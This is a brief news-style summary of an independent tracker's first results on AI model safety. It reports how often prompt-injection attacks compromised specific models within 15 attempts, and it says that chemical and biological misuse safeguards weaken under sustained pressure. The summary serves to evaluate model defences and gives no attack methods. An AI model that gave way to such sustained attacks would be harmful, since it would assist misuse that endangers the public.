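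iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences in resistance to prompt injection among the tracker's first results. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. FAR.AI's findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro involved a different model and a different type of attack, so they don't conflict with Google's result here. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a test that allows only a few attempts can make them look stronger than they are.
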